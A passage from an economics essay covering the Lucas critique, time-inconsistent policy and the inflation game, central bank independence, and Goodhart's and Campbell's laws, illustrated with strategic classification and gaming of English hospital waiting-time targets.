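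The lettuce market shows how this can happen. Suppose a group of wheat farmers would switch to lettuce if they expected at least 10 dollars a crate, and would then harvest 15 thousand crates together. As long as the guaranteed price is below 10 dollars, the market supplies five thousand more crates for each extra dollar, and this rate looks structural. If the government guarantees 11 dollars, the model predicts a harvest of 55 thousand crates, but the actual harvest is 70 thousand. No farmer's costs have changed, but the rate described only the farmers who were already growing lettuce.

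Lubik and Surico also question DSGE models because many of them describe the central bank by a simple rule without explaining why it would choose that rule. Lucas similarly complained that the older models did not fully specify people's decisions.

### Interventions too small to notice

In *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003), Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed using ordinary fitted models only to predict the effects of modest interventions. An intervention is modest if it is too small to make people revise their beliefs about the central bank's rule. People learn the rule by watching what the bank does, and they are used to small departures from it.

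Whether an intervention is modest depends on how long it lasts as well as how large it is. Suppose a central bank's interest rate typically departs from its rule by a quarter of a point each quarter, at random and independently. Over four quarters these departures partly cancel, and their typical total is half a point. If the bank stays a quarter of a point above its rule for all four quarters, the total is 1 point, twice the typical amount, and people may begin to wonder whether the rule has changed. After four years the total is 4 points, four times the typical total for that period, and few people would still attribute it to chance. Leeper and Zha's measure also weights each departure by its effect on the economy.

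They found that many of the interventions the Fed routinely considers are modest but still large enough to affect the economy. Lubik and Surico suggest that the effect on output of the policy shift around 1980 may have been modest in the same sense, which would help explain why even their corrected test seldom found a break there. The approach is useful for Sims's question of what a central bank should do next month, but it cannot evaluate a new rule, because a new rule is supposed to change what people expect.

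### Building a new rule from old surprises

A newer method does aim to evaluate new rules without requiring a complete model of people's preferences. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, assume that households and firms care about the path they expect interest rates to follow, not the rule that produces it. Under this assumption, an economist can imitate a new rule by adding announcements to the old one. The central bank makes a surprise change today and announces at the same time how it will depart from the old rule later. If people expect the same path as under the new rule, they will behave the same way.

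*Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* (Fujiwara and Pagan, 2024) gives a small example. Inflation equals 0.99 times the inflation people expect for the next period, minus the interest rate, plus the effect of oil prices. An oil shock directly adds one point to inflation in this period and another in the next. Under the old rule, the central bank raises the interest rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation. The question is what an oil shock would do if the bank kept the interest rate at its normal level instead.

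| Event under the old rule | Inflation now | Inflation next period | Interest rate now | Interest rate next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Surprise one-point addition to the interest rate now | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Announcement now of a one-point addition next period | −0.22 | −0.48 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Oil shock, minus 2.19 surprises, minus 1.10 announcements | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

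The last row combines the others so that the interest rate does not move in either period. Inflation rises by 1.99 points now and 1 point next period, which is exactly what the model gives if we solve it directly with a fixed interest rate. An economist who had measured the effects in the first three rows could have calculated the last row without knowing the model's equations.

People have to hear the announcement in advance. In 1995 Sims and Zha proposed imitating a new rule with a fresh surprise in each period. That would also keep the interest rate at its normal level here, but people would still expect the central bank to fight inflation next period. They would therefore expect less inflation, and the calculated rise now would be only 1.47 points instead of 1.99. The difference of about half a point is the effect of expectations that Lucas warned about.

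McKay and Wolf's assumption holds in many standard models of the business cycle, but it fails when the central bank knows something that the public does not. People then try to infer what the bank knows from what it does, and the inference depends on the bank's rule. McKay and Wolf cite Lucas's 1972 model as a case where their method does not work. The method also assumes that a change twice as large has twice the effect. It is therefore better suited to comparing ways of smoothing booms and recessions than to evaluating a permanent change, such as a new inflation target.

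Data are also scarce. Matching a path exactly over many quarters requires as many kinds of measured surprise as there are quarters. McKay and Wolf had two, one that had moved interest rates briefly and one that had moved them more gradually. For each new rule, they chose the combination that came closest to it and used that to study how the economy would respond to a setback in the technology for producing investment goods. The match was good for four of the five policies they tried, including one that targeted total spending in the economy, but poor for holding the interest rate fixed.

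Fujiwara and Pagan doubt that economists can measure even these responses reliably. In their example, an economist observes inflation and the interest rate, but oil shocks, surprises and announcements all affect them. Two series are not enough to separate three causes unless the economist already knows a good deal about the model. McKay and Wolf use outside records of past policy surprises for this reason, but Fujiwara and Pagan think McKay and Wolf's statistical procedure is unlikely to recover the right responses. They also object that the method assumes monetary policy affects the economy only through interest rates, which may not be true. In slides from 2026, Wolf still sees a role for structural models in filling in policy effects that nobody has measured.

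### Populations of language models

Some researchers now use language models to simulate people. They instruct a model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old nurse with a certain income and political views, repeat this for thousands of invented people, and add up the answers. The instructions could in principle describe any policy, including one that no government has tried.

In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the idea on 70 survey experiments from the United States, which had measured 476 effects. The effects they predicted with GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the model's training text. This is a strong result for survey experiments, but these often measure how people answer a question after reading a short message, and respondents seldom have money at stake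 or need to guess what everyone else will do. A high correlation also does not guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size.

In *General Social Agents* (2025), Benjamin Manning and John Horton came closer to Lucas's problem by testing situations for which no human data existed. They designed a family of 883,320 new games and gave language models instructions based on theories of how people reason about each other. They adjusted these instructions to fit human play in a few related games. In a random sample of 1,500 of the new games, the instructed models predicted people's choices better on average than either standard game theory or the same models without the instructions. This suggests that language models can do more than repeat behaviour recorded in their training text. However, the experiment measured how people first play a game, whereas Lucas was concerned with what people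 do once they understand a new rule.

A simulated household could respond wrongly to a new policy in two opposite ways. It might repeat habits that real people formed under old policies, as a reduced-form model does. Or it might behave like a household in an economics textbook, because its training text includes many of them. For example, it might keep spending as before when told of a temporary tax surcharge because textbook theory predicts it, whether or not real households would. Researchers could check for both errors by recording the simulation's predictions about policies adopted after the training text ends and comparing them with what people did.

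Accurate answers from individuals would still not be enough, because the people in a market affect one another. Simulated lettuce growers who expect $10 a crate might correctly say how much they would plant, but if they all planted that much, the price would be $7.

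## Why an optimal plan stops being optimal once people rely on it

Lucas criticised analysts for leaving out how people's expectations depend on policy. But a government can model those expectations correctly and still fail to carry out its best plan. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows this with the example of a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will protect them. So they build there, and army engineers then construct the levees.

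Nobody in this story makes a mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose living by the river is worth 10 million dollars to the owners, floods would do 50 million dollars of damage to unprotected houses, and levees that prevent the damage cost taxpayers 30 million. Compared with an empty plain, houses leave society 20 million dollars worse off with levees and 40 million worse off without them. The best plan is to refuse levees and keep the plain empty. But once the houses are there, building levees saves 20 million, and owners who foresee this gain 10 million by moving in.

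Unlike people on the flood plain, inventors believe the government's promise when it offers patents, and the government then has a reason to break it. Once someone has invented a drug, society gains most if every firm may copy it, so a government that considered only the present would cancel the patent. Inventors who expected that would invent less. Both plans are time inconsistent, because each is best when announced but no longer best to carry out once people have made their choices.

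Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on society's goals and that officials know the size and timing of their policies' effects. The plan's failure therefore has a different cause from the shifting parameters of the Lucas critique. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require conflict between rulers and citizens.

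### The term that drops out

In the simplest version, the government takes two decisions, *g*₁ and *g*₂, and people take two of their own, *x*₁ and *x*₂. People choose *x*₁ with a view to what they expect *g*₂ to be. Let *S* be society's welfare, and let ∂*S*/∂*g*₂ stand for the change in *S* per small change in *g*₂ when everything else stays the same. A government that plans both decisions at the start should choose *g*₂ so that

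∂*S*/∂*g*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*g*₂) + (∂*x*₁/∂*g*₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

The last term is how expecting *g*₂ affects what people do beforehand. By the time the government carries out *g*₂, people have already chosen *x*₁. A government that decides afresh will therefore drop the last term and set the sum of the first two to zero. Its choice will match the original plan only if people's earlier choices don't depend on *g*₂, or if changing those choices would not affect welfare. Economists call the policy of choosing afresh each time "discretion".

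Officials who start with a poor model and keep correcting it can end up with a discretionary policy too. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that used an investment tax credit to steady the economy. In each round, econometricians estimated how firms invest, the government computed the best credit as if that relation were fixed, and firms adapted. The process usually settled down, but always on a policy that some simple rule could beat. In one case, the first two rounds improved results, but the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the process never settled, and the economy fluctuated more with each round.

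### The inflation game

Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed this into a theory of how central banks behave. In the following version, with invented numbers, π is inflation in percent, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and *y* is how far output is above normal, also in percent. As in Lucas's Phillips curve, only surprise inflation raises output, here point for point, so *y* = π − πᵉ. The central bank wants to minimise

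loss = π² + 0.5(*y* − 2)².

The policymaker dislikes inflation and would like output 2 percent above normal. Income taxes and unemployment benefits may lead people to work less than would be best for everyone, and if so, the public would welcome the extra output too.

Suppose the bank promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the bank keeps its word. Then π and *y* are both zero, and the loss is 0.5 × 2² = 2.

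If people believe the promise and the bank breaks it, *y* equals π. The loss is then π² + 0.5(π − 2)², which is smallest where 2π + (π − 2) = 0, so the bank chooses inflation of 2/3 percent. The loss is 4/9 + 8/9, or about 1.33, so even the public is better off than if the bank had kept its promise.

But people can work this out as well. Whatever inflation they expect, the bank's best choice satisfies 2π + (π − πᵉ − 2) = 0, which gives the reaction function

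π = (2 + πᵉ)/3.

Its only fixed point is 1 percent. People expect 1 percent, the bank delivers it, output is normal, and the loss is 1 + 2 = 3. If the bank delivered zero while people expected 1 percent, output would fall to 1 percent below normal and the loss would rise to 0.5 × 3² = 4.5.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
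| People believe the promise and the bank keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| People foresee the temptation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| People foresee the temptation but the bank resists it | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4.5 |

### Binding rules

A law forcing the bank to deliver zero inflation would cut the loss from 3 to 2. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. The delay would make it almost impossible to exploit expectations people already held. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice if one was broken.

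A rule only helps if the government can't easily repeal it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives "no flood relief, period" as an example of a rule, but a legislature might well abandon it when a flooded town is on the evening news. A ban on building in the flood plain is more likely to last because, if officials enforce it, no town will be there to need relief.

A rule that is hard to change can also be a bad one. Kydland and Prescott thought that, until economists understood business cycles better, constant growth of the money supply was safer than active policy. Milton Friedman had wanted to write such a rule into the US constitution. Rogoff (2021) argues in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* that this would have been a mistake, because changes in payment systems that Friedman did not foresee later made the demand for money very unstable. In practice, central banks keep some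 freedom to revise their commitments. Clayton and Schaab count at least four major updates to New Zealand's inflation target since 1990.

### Reputation

A central bank that plays the game every year may keep its promises to protect its reputation. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), people trust the bank until it breaks a promise. They then expect the discretionary rate of inflation for one period before trusting it again. In the game above, breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces the bank's loss by 0.67 this year but raises it from 2 to 3 next year. The bank will keep its promise if *q*, the weight it gives next year's losses relative to this year's, is at least 2/3.

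A less patient bank has to make a less ambitious promise. If it promises inflation of *r* percent, it gains (2/3)(1 − *r*)² by cheating and loses *q*(1 − *r*²) the year after. With *q* = 0.5, the gain and the loss are equal at *r* = 1/7, so the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.14 percent.

Barro and Gordon's own result was less favourable. They assumed that the benefit of surprise inflation rises in proportion to its size, even as output nears a target. The gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation then equals the penalty, but the penalty comes a period later, so no central bank that discounts the future will keep the promise. The lowest credible inflation rate is (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*) times the rate under discretion, where *q* is the discount factor, or about 5 percent of it when *q* is 0.9. They expected *q* to be low in wartime, which would help to explain why wars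 bring inflation.

Reputation also fails to restrain the bank if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last year the bank has nothing to lose by cheating, so people expect discretion then, however it has behaved before. That leaves no penalty for cheating in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Even in a game with no known end, the result depends on how long people withhold their trust after the bank cheats, and Barro and Gordon admitted they had no satisfactory way to determine this.

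### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed leaving the central banker free to decide but choosing someone unusually averse to inflation. If the banker in the game multiplies π² by *w* when weighing losses, people expect inflation of 1/*w* percent. A banker with *w* = 3 therefore lowers expected inflation from 1 percent to a third of 1 percent.

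The drawback appears when the economy suffers shocks. Suppose that after people have formed their expectations, an equally likely good or bad harvest raises or lowers output by 2 points. A banker who shares the public's preferences uses surprise inflation to reduce the swing in output to 1.33 points either way, and the public's average loss is 4.33. A banker who cares only about inflation keeps it at zero but lets output swing by the full 2 points, for an average loss of 4. A banker with *w* = 3 lets output swing by 1.71 points, and the average loss is 3.66, the lowest of the three. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

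One refinement lets the government overrule the central banker but penalizes it for doing so. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer credit the idea to Susanne Lohmann and note that a central bank under this arrangement would respond proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

Rogoff recalls that referees called an independent central bank a "superficial veil" that a government could strip away whenever it liked. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (McCallum, 1995) made a similar objection to contracts that penalise a central bank for inflation. The government has to enforce the contract, and if it also wants surprise inflation, the contract has only moved the problem from the bank to the government. Rogoff answers that barriers can work without being absolute, because interfering with an independent bank takes time and attracts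 attention.

### Evidence from central bank independence

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen OECD countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. They found little sign that political control affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. This fits the inflation game, in which output is normal whether inflation is zero or 1 percent. It gives less support to Rogoff's trade-off, under which more independent banks would allow larger swings in employment.

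Many governments then made their central banks more independent. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, no central bank counted as strongly independent in the 1980s, but 13 of 26 in advanced economies and 15 of 70 elsewhere did by 2003. Inflation fell across the world over roughly the same period. Rogoff accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped, but gives most of the credit to independence because of when inflation fell in different countries. An article from the Cato Institute reports the contrary argument, that technology and globalisation caused much of the fall and people overstated the central banks' part.

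The cross-country comparisons also have weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* warns that independence may be only the immediate cause of low inflation. A public that hates inflation, for example, might both demand an independent bank and punish any government that let prices rise. The review also questions how researchers turn legal provisions into scores, and notes that some samples mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, even though central banks behave quite differently under the two. Cargill's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* (2016) challenges the evidence more broadly. The Federal Reserve ranks high on the usual indices, yet the United States had high inflation in the 1970s. Independence probably helped, especially in developing countries, but these comparisons can't show that it worked by removing the temptation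 in the game.

### Whether central bankers give in

Some economists doubt that the temptation has much effect. Mervyn King, then at the Bank of England, assumed that central banks do not want output above normal. If the 2 in the loss function becomes 0, discretion gives zero inflation. McCallum, in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, found this unrealistic because he believed the Fed would have welcomed lower unemployment if it came without inflation. But he thought that sensible central bankers see that regular surprises are impossible and stop trying to create them. In the game, such a banker treats *y* as zero whatever the inflation rate, and so chooses zero inflation without any law or contract. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, likewise held that central banks earn trust through a long record of keeping their word, and seldom by binding themselves in advance.

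The inflation of the 1970s may not be evidence against them. McCallum points out that from 1974 until late 1980, John Taylor's rule for setting interest rates would have put the Fed's rate at least 3 points higher than it was. He adds that some important central banks had not yet decided that inflation depended on monetary policy at all. If so, they misunderstood how the economy worked, whereas the game assumes they understood it. But McCallum's argument depends on the banker's good sense, because the gain from a surprise remains and an official about to leave office might take it.

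### What a proof of optimality leaves open

If nothing unexpected happens during a rocket's flight, the second half of the best course is still the best way to finish from the halfway point, because the rocket's position doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of how engineers will steer it later. Kydland and Prescott argued that optimal control theory, the mathematics of such planning, suits systems that respond only to present and past decisions. People also respond to the decisions they expect, so part of the benefit of a future action arrives before the action does. Once it has arrived, the planner has less reason to go through with the action.

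Suppose the government in the lettuce market wants cheaper lettuce, and an official proves that the best plan is to guarantee growers 9 dollars a crate. Once growers have believed the guarantee and brought in a larger harvest, lettuce is cheap whether or not the government pays them. An official who then solves the problem again, with the same model and goal, may find that it is best to pay nothing. Growers who foresee this will not plant the extra lettuce.

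The original proof is correct, but it compares plans on the assumption that the government will carry out whichever one it announces. Someone has to show separately that the planner, whether an official or an AI system, will still want to follow the plan at each later date or will be unable to do anything else. One way to find such a plan is to work out what the planner would choose at the last decision and reason backwards from there. In the inflation game, this gives inflation of 1 percent and a loss of 3. The bank will certainly keep to this plan, but it is worse than the promise nobody believed.

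## Goodhart's and Campbell's laws: measures that fail once they become targets

In the 1970s, many central banks made their promises easier to believe by committing to a number that everyone could check, such as the growth of the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relations between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were often in the measures that central banks had chosen. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said that the bank gave up its monetary targets because they had stopped working.

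### Two laws and a later paraphrase

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, saw this happen to one of his own equations. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, he recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the British public's demand for money was predictable. In 1970 he reported a fairly stable relation between money, incomes and interest rates. It held for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. According to Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, another economist at the Bank judged such equations accurate enough to guide monetary policy. The Bank used Goodhart's work as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since interest rates now seemed enough to control the money supply.

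The £M3 equation broke down within a couple of years, though the M1 equation held up. Once the limits had gone, banks competed for customers by paying much more interest on large deposits. Some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed, which raised £M3 without any extra spending. Goodhart thinks the change of regime explains a large part of the breakdown. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead, and most British monetarists went on trusting £M3 because a surge in inflation followed the surge in the measure.

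Goodhart turned the experience into a joke in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, which he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). "Goodhart's Law" was that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it "for control purposes". In a short article that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line with no deep analysis behind it, unlike the Lucas critique. He also thinks it covers more than the critique, because officials who have set a target want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore signs of manipulation.

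The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion while studying how to evaluate social programmes. In a 1976 passage quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), he warned that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and that the number will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". School tests were one of his examples. Scores can be a good guide to what pupils know while teachers aim at general competence, but once high scores become the aim, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too. Goodhart's law concerns only the damage to the measure. Campbell's paper appeared a year after Goodhart's, but Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first.

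The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper about the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which reveals less about individual students the more everyone expects to get one. Computer scientists often present her sentence as the law itself, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) does. Her version covers any measure, whereas Goodhart wrote about statistical relations that governments try to exploit.

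### Noise, extremes, broken causes and gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. The simplest is selection on noise. Suppose a government ranks schools by test score to find the best ones. Each score is the school's true quality plus luck, such as an unusually able year group. Quality averages 50 and luck averages zero, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points. A school that scores 80 has probably been both good and lucky, and the best estimate of its quality is 65. The quality of the top-ranked schools will therefore be lower, on average, than their scores, even if no school knows about the ranking.

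*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can discount each score according to how noisy it is. In a small school, the variance of luck might be three times that of quality, so a score of 80 implies an expected quality of only 57.5. If the variance of luck in a large school is a quarter that of quality, a score of 70 implies an expected quality of 66, and the government should prefer the large school. Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless call this failure unavoidable. Discounting corrects for the expected effect of luck, but the government still can't be sure which school is best.

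El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage also depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. With bell-shaped errors, a higher score still indicates a better school on average. But if clerks occasionally enter a number unrelated to the school, such as part of a phone number, a school with 800 points is at the top because of a mistake, and its expected quality is average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

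A measure can also fail at extremes beyond the range of past data. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a gale stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a straight line may fit the relation between homework and test scores among pupils who do up to an hour a night, but that is little evidence that setting six hours would raise scores further.

In other cases, the person using the measure breaks the causal link between it and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If they build enough in one place, the windmills slow the wind. The measurements were correct, and the builder may have understood perfectly how wind behaves. A teacher who changes pupils' marks breaks the link more directly, by raising the marks without teaching the pupils anything.

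Gaming happens when other people, with their own goals, act on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

Noise and extreme values can spoil a measurement even when nobody reacts to it, as with measurements of the wind. Someone has to intervene to break a causal link, but nobody has to respond to the intervention. Of these failures, only gaming always involves people responding to the measure or its reward. People can also react without gaming, as in Goodhart's own case. British banks raised their interest rates to win customers, not to mislead the Bank of England. The Bank had changed what was profitable, which broke the link between money and income in much the way Lucas described.

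A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Keeping the ranking formula secret might stop schools from gaming it, but the lucky schools would still rank highest.

### A game between designer and applicant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) formulates gaming as a mathematical problem. It begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books in their homes, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread.

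In their model, the designer moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that makes

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

as large as possible. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a person who would otherwise be rejected makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The designer wants decisions that are right for people's original features, but sees only the changed ones.

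Suppose the school wants to admit children whose homes had at least 100 books before it announced its rule. A book costs 2 dollars, and a place is worth 100 dollars to any family. If the school announces a cutoff of 100, a family with 51 books will buy 49 more for 98 dollars, and the school will admit everyone who started with 51 or more. If it announces a cutoff of 149, a family with 100 books will still buy 49, but a family with 99 would have to spend 100 dollars and would gain nothing. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their families have had to buy books they had no use for.

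Hardt and colleagues prove that raising the cutoff in this way is close to optimal whenever the cost of a change is a number assigned to the final position minus a number assigned to the starting one. A computer can then find the right cutoff efficiently from examples. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

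The designer also has to know the costs. If some families can buy second-hand books for 1 dollar each, they can meet the cutoff of 149 with as few as 50 books of their own. No single cutoff is then right for both groups.

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed their messages only slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats the experiment with a classifier that ignores gaming, which was 81 percent accurate when nobody reacted and about 54 percent accurate when spammers did, barely better than chance. Both papers calculated the spammers' reactions from an assumed cost function, so the results show the damage gaming could do rather than what real spammers would do.

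Some responses to a target are real improvements rather than gaming. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, distinguishes features that affect the outcome from those that only accompany it. Studying harder for an entrance test makes a pupil a better candidate, but having parents who buy books does not. A designer who knows which features have a causal effect can reward those and encourage real improvement. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction (*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, 2026).

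### Neglecting what nobody measures

A target can do harm even if nobody manipulates the measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that consist of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week, and spends 20 on material in the test and 20 on everything else. If the value to pupils is the product of the two, it is 400. The school then offers a small bonus for test scores. Only hours spent on the test now earn extra money, so a teacher who cares only about money spends all 40 on it, and the value to pupils falls to zero. It stays at zero even if the bonus persuades the teacher to work 50 hours, all of them on the test.

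The scores in this example accurately reflect what pupils know of the tested material. Most teachers also care about their pupils, so the real effect should be milder. But the example shows why a fixed salary, or only a weak incentive, may work best when important tasks are hard to measure. Adding more indicators doesn't easily solve the problem. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) summarise the model as showing that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

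Some teachers cheat outright. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test records from Chicago's public schools for classrooms with both unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns in pupils' answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure may be higher, because correcting a few scattered answers leaves little trace. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as Campbell would have expected.

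### Hospital waiting times in England

In 2000 the English government set out to limit waits for planned hospital treatment to 18 months by March 2001 and then, in steps, to 6 months by December 2005. It also set targets for ambulances and emergency departments. The government published each hospital's results, gave successful managers more freedom and could dismiss those who failed. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

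They found large improvements in the reported figures, along with evidence of gaming for each target.

| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some services managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000; the worst managed nearly 70 percent in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" some response times to under 8 minutes |
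| Emergency departments deal with patients within 4 hours | The share staying longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they could see them in time |
| Waits for planned admission stay below a falling maximum | By March 2003 almost nobody had waited over 12 months | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 hospital trusts they checked |

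In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is the most serious form of Holmström and Milgrom's problem, because the reported waiting times for new patients may have been accurate.

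Managers also respond to the targets they expect in future. Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so factory directors avoided exceeding the current target by much. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the English improvement was real. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, estimated it by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries had a common health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its health service and chose not to adopt the English regime. They compared how waits changed in each country between 1997 and 2004, leaving out the year of transition. If waits in both would have followed the same trend without the targets, the difference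 between the two changes is the effect of the targets.

The average English wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceed, fell by 55 days. The shortest waits rose by about a day. These figures are hard to explain by gaming alone. Hospitals could suspend patients from the official list, and suspended time did not count towards the target. But Propper and colleagues measured the whole time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission, so suspensions would not have shortened the waits they recorded.

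Planned admissions also rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland, with no sign that hospitals sent patients home sooner or admitted fewer emergencies. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points among heart attack patients. Deaths among emergency patients as a whole did not change significantly.

Hospitals still manipulated their waiting lists. For each extra percentage point of patients about to exceed the limit, an English hospital admitted just under 1 percent more patients in the next quarter, suspended about 2 percent more from the list and removed 2.7 percent more. Some removals were legitimate, such as when a patient had already been treated elsewhere. But the data on deaths and waits cover only people who reached hospital, so they would miss anyone harmed after being wrongly removed.

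Two other comparisons support the view that targets worked. Propper and colleagues report that *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), which compared England with Wales, also found shorter waits under the English targets. The blog post *When big brother knows best* (2018) reports a study of the four-hour rule in emergency departments, which found that the rule cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14 percent. The rule also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them, at considerable cost, but the researchers attributed the lives saved mainly to the shorter waits.

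The English targets therefore achieved much of what the government wanted, despite the gaming. Propper and colleagues suggest that extra money helped, as did staff's support for the goal and the years of notice, which gave hospitals time to reorganise. The choice of measure probably mattered too. Unlike a family buying books it never reads to satisfy a school, a hospital that really shortens its waits achieves part of the goal, because patients dislike waiting in itself.

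### Making targets harder to game

Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data, more in-person inspections and some uncertainty about what inspectors will check. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is a weak defence for a classifier, because outsiders can learn the rule from leaks or from the classifier's decisions. Random checks avoid much of this problem. For example, drivers who know where every speed camera is may still slow down if they can't tell which are switched on.

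A measure that works well on old records may fail once people know about it. The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis found that a system for monitoring deaths in general practices would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that the system would have caught him if he had known its threshold, because he seemed able to stop killing whenever he thought he was under suspicion.

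## Whether a published forecast can still come true

A published forecast can change behaviour because people who believe it may revise their plans. Unlike the targets set for hospitals and teachers, it can do this without rewards or penalties. Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that such reactions ruled out accurate public forecasts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon used a theorem from topology to show that a forecast can still be correct after people react to it.

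### Holmes and Moriarty

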